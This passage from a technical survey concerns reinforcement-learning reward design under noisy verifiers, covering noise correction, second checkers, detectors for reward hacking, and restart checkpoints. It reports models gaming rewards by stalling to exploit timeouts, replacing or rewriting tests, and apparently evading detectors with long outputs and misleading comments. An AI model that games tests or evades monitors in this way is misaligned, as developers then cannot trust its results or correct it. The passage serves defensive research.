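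Even then, there may be little to correct. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with random errors in 10% of the verdicts. Its two runs reached 91% and 106% of the result obtained with an exact verifier.

Correction matters more when training penalizes drift from the starting model, because random errors then lower the final success rate, which *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also proves. Dividing by J restores the balance between reward and penalty. If the error rates were the same on every task, a smaller penalty would have much the same effect.

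El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples, and their correction raised scores by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Part of the mathematics gain may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring a standard limit on the size of each policy change raised the uncorrected score by about 6 points in a short test.

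Cai and colleagues found the forward version more stable when errors were frequent. The forward version can also estimate b during training by sending about a tenth of rejections to a small language model. In one test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

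The backward version becomes erratic as J approaches zero. With both error rates at 45%, a pass is worth +5.5 and a failure −4.5, so each wrong verdict introduces a large error. Forward correction can also fail. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) tested it in supervised learning with the true error rates, and accuracy still peaked early, then fell back to the level without correction. Networks can memorize the wrong labels in a fixed dataset, and a policy could do something similar if it meets the same faulty specification on every pass through its tasks.

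### Why these corrections don't stop exploits

Both corrections assume that every incorrect output is equally likely to pass. Consider again the reward that treats timeouts as passes, with honest attempts passing 20% of the time and stalling programs 95%. Once 90% of incorrect outputs are hard to check, a = 85.5%, b = 0 and J = 0.145. The backward correction then gives:

```
pass              =  (1 − 0.855) / 0.145             =  +1.0
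failure           =  (0 − 0.855) / 0.145             =  −5.9
honest attempt    =  0.20 × 1.0  +  0.80 × (−5.9)    =  −4.5
stalling program  =  0.95 × 1.0  +  0.05 × (−5.9)    =  +0.7
```

Stalling still earns a higher reward even though the error rates are exactly right. If J is positive, a correction that uses only the verdict and two average rates always gives a pass a higher reward than a failure, so the approach that passes more often still ranks higher. Reversing that ranking requires information that distinguishes stalling programs from correct ones.

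Zhu and Kang show a milder version of this failure with wrong answer keys. When half the keys were wrong, the forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct keys. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction failed even when given the true error rates. Four other modifications of GRPO did not solve the problem either. Wrong keys are tied to particular questions, and nobody appears to have tested either correction against an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

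### A second checker for rejected outputs

When a verifier mostly errs by rejecting correct outputs, another checker can review the rejections. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. A rule-based checker compares each answer with the answer key, and a small language model rechecks the answer only if the rules reject it.

They first examined about 226,000 answers that the rules had rejected. Two larger language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. Most of the false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

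These errors removed much of the training signal on hard problems. Early in one run, the rules found no correct answer in 50% of the groups of eight, while the larger models found none in 35%. In the 15% of groups that make up the difference, the rules rejected every correct answer, so GRPO reinforced none of them.

Adding the second checker improved results by up to 10% on problems that Xu and colleagues chose because they were hard to check. Gupta and Joshi report an overall gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. The increase in time is small because the second checker has only 1.5 billion parameters and is not run on accepted answers.

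For the same reason, it can't remove an unsound acceptance, but it can add new ones. Suppose the first verifier has the error rates from the audit example, with a = 1% and b = 15%. A second checker then wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect outputs it reviews and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct ones:

```
unsound acceptance   =  0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05  =  5.95%
spurious rejection   =  0.15 × 0.20         =  3%
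J                    =  0.91   (previously 0.84)
```

J improves even though unsound acceptance has risen sixfold. On hard tasks, where 40 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the two checkers together would reward about 57 wrong outputs and 39 correct ones, while the first verifier alone would reward about 10 wrong and 34 correct. If the policy learns to produce wrong outputs that the second checker accepts, even more wrong outputs would earn reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported.

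An SMT reward can limit this risk by using a second checker only for unknown verdicts, preferably a proof checker rather than a language model. Refutations don't need a second check because they come with a counterexample.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged outputs

If nobody can close a loophole yet, a detector may still recognize some outputs that use it, and training can penalize those outputs or leave them out of the update. A direct comparison used Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems, with a loophole that let the model replace the function running the tests. Without a defence, the model found the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps and ended up cheating on about 79% of the evaluation problems.

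With a perfect detector, penalizing cheating outputs reduced cheating to about zero, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9%. In both cases the model solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole. Discarding was slightly weaker because it removed only outputs that needed the cheat to pass. The model could still earn reward for a correct solution that also replaced the tests, so it kept replacing them, and did so increasingly often.

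Less accurate detectors sometimes failed to stop cheating. In most runs, cheating was either suppressed completely or reached 40% to 60%. Across all accuracy levels, cheating exceeded 20% in a total of four runs with discarding and one with penalties. However, at the same detector accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 points higher with discarding, because penalties also punished solutions that did not cheat.

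In the failed penalty run, the detector caught 90% of cheats. A cheat that got through earned 3.5, while a detected cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure:

```
average reward for cheating  =  0.9 × 0.5  +  0.1 × 3.5  =  0.8
honest failure               =  0.5
```

Cheating therefore paid better than failing honestly. Lowering the reward for a detected cheat to −0.5 would have reduced the average to −0.1.

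For an SMT reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for an honest failure, a detector that catches a share d of exploits needs to score them below −(1 − d)/d:

| Share of exploits caught | Score for a caught exploit must be below |
|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 |
| 70% | −0.43 |
| 50% | −1 |
| 10% | −9 |

Large penalties can greatly reduce the average reward for correct programs if the detector sometimes flags them. With a 5% false alarm rate, a penalty score of −1 lowers the average reward for a correct program to 0.90, and a score of −9 lowers it to 0.50.

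Running programs on concrete inputs is a good way to detect incorrect ones, and it raises no false alarms if the specification is right. Testing a few arrays with more than two elements would catch the edit that Alive2 wrongly approved. But random inputs would almost never catch a program that fails only when two 64-bit numbers multiply to one particular value. For such programs, scoring timeouts as zero is a better defence than a penalty.

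The kind of error a detector makes also matters. In the LeetCode experiments, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) was only 80% accurate during training. It still prevented cheating in every penalty run, whereas the artificial detector with 90% accuracy and random errors did not. The probe may have detected an earlier stage of cheating, but nobody has confirmed this.

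The model may also have learned to evade its detectors. In runs where cheating took over, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one run, which discarded responses flagged by a language model, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which that detector performed poorly. In another run, the cheats that the probe missed had more code comments, some of them misleading. Each pattern appeared in only one or two runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

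Wu and Tang used activations more gradually, reducing the advantage of outputs that scored high on their shortcut direction. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut Phi-4-mini's rate of test rewriting from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised its honest success rate from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same direction only during generation lowered the rate of test rewriting much less, to 72.3%.

Penalizing every questionable success may also slow early learning. *FAPO* studies outputs that reach the right answer through guesses or skipped steps. These outputs help a policy improve quickly at first, but rewarding them like sound solutions teaches it unreliable reasoning. The farm program that called a leaked helper is a similar case.

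### Choosing where to restart

After repairing the reward, the designer can continue training from the gamed policy or go back to an earlier checkpoint. No experiment seems to compare these options directly, but several results are relevant to the choice.

The strongest reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint is that a policy that has learned to game the reward may rarely solve problems without the exploit. Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of its problems after learning to rewrite the tests. If all problems were equally hard, 9% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct solution at that rate, compared with 57% at a checkpoint that solves 10%. Once the repaired verifier stops rewarding the exploit, most of the gamed policy's groups would provide no training signal, so training from it could be very slow.

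A policy that has already learned to cheat may also find new exploits more easily, as when Khalifa and colleagues' model carried its cheating over to other problems. Supervised training on a gamed run's outputs can also pass the cheating to another model, so a designer should check those outputs before reusing them. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering such outputs by true correctness removed the inherited cheating.

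The best evidence for continuing comes from Moya and colleagues' digit experiment. Their policy was first trained on equal numbers of exploits and correct answers, yet the audit correction brought it to 97.2%. Because that training included many correct answers, the result is weak evidence about a policy that has nearly lost the ability to solve the task. Continuing is more promising after a plateau, when the policy still solves many problems and uses the exploit mainly on the rest.

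A policy may attempt an exploit long before it succeeds, as Wu and Tang's did, so reward curves are a poor guide to which checkpoints are free of the exploit. A designer can instead score saved checkpoints with the repaired reward, using a set of tasks that includes some with no legitimate solution, and look for failed attempts as well as successful exploits. It is sensible to restart training from the latest checkpoint that solves a reasonable share of tasks and rarely attempts the exploit.

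If two checkpoints look equally good, the designer can train both for a short time on the repaired reward and compare them using an oracle. The comparison should include related tasks left out of the gamed run, where the exploit may have taken another form.
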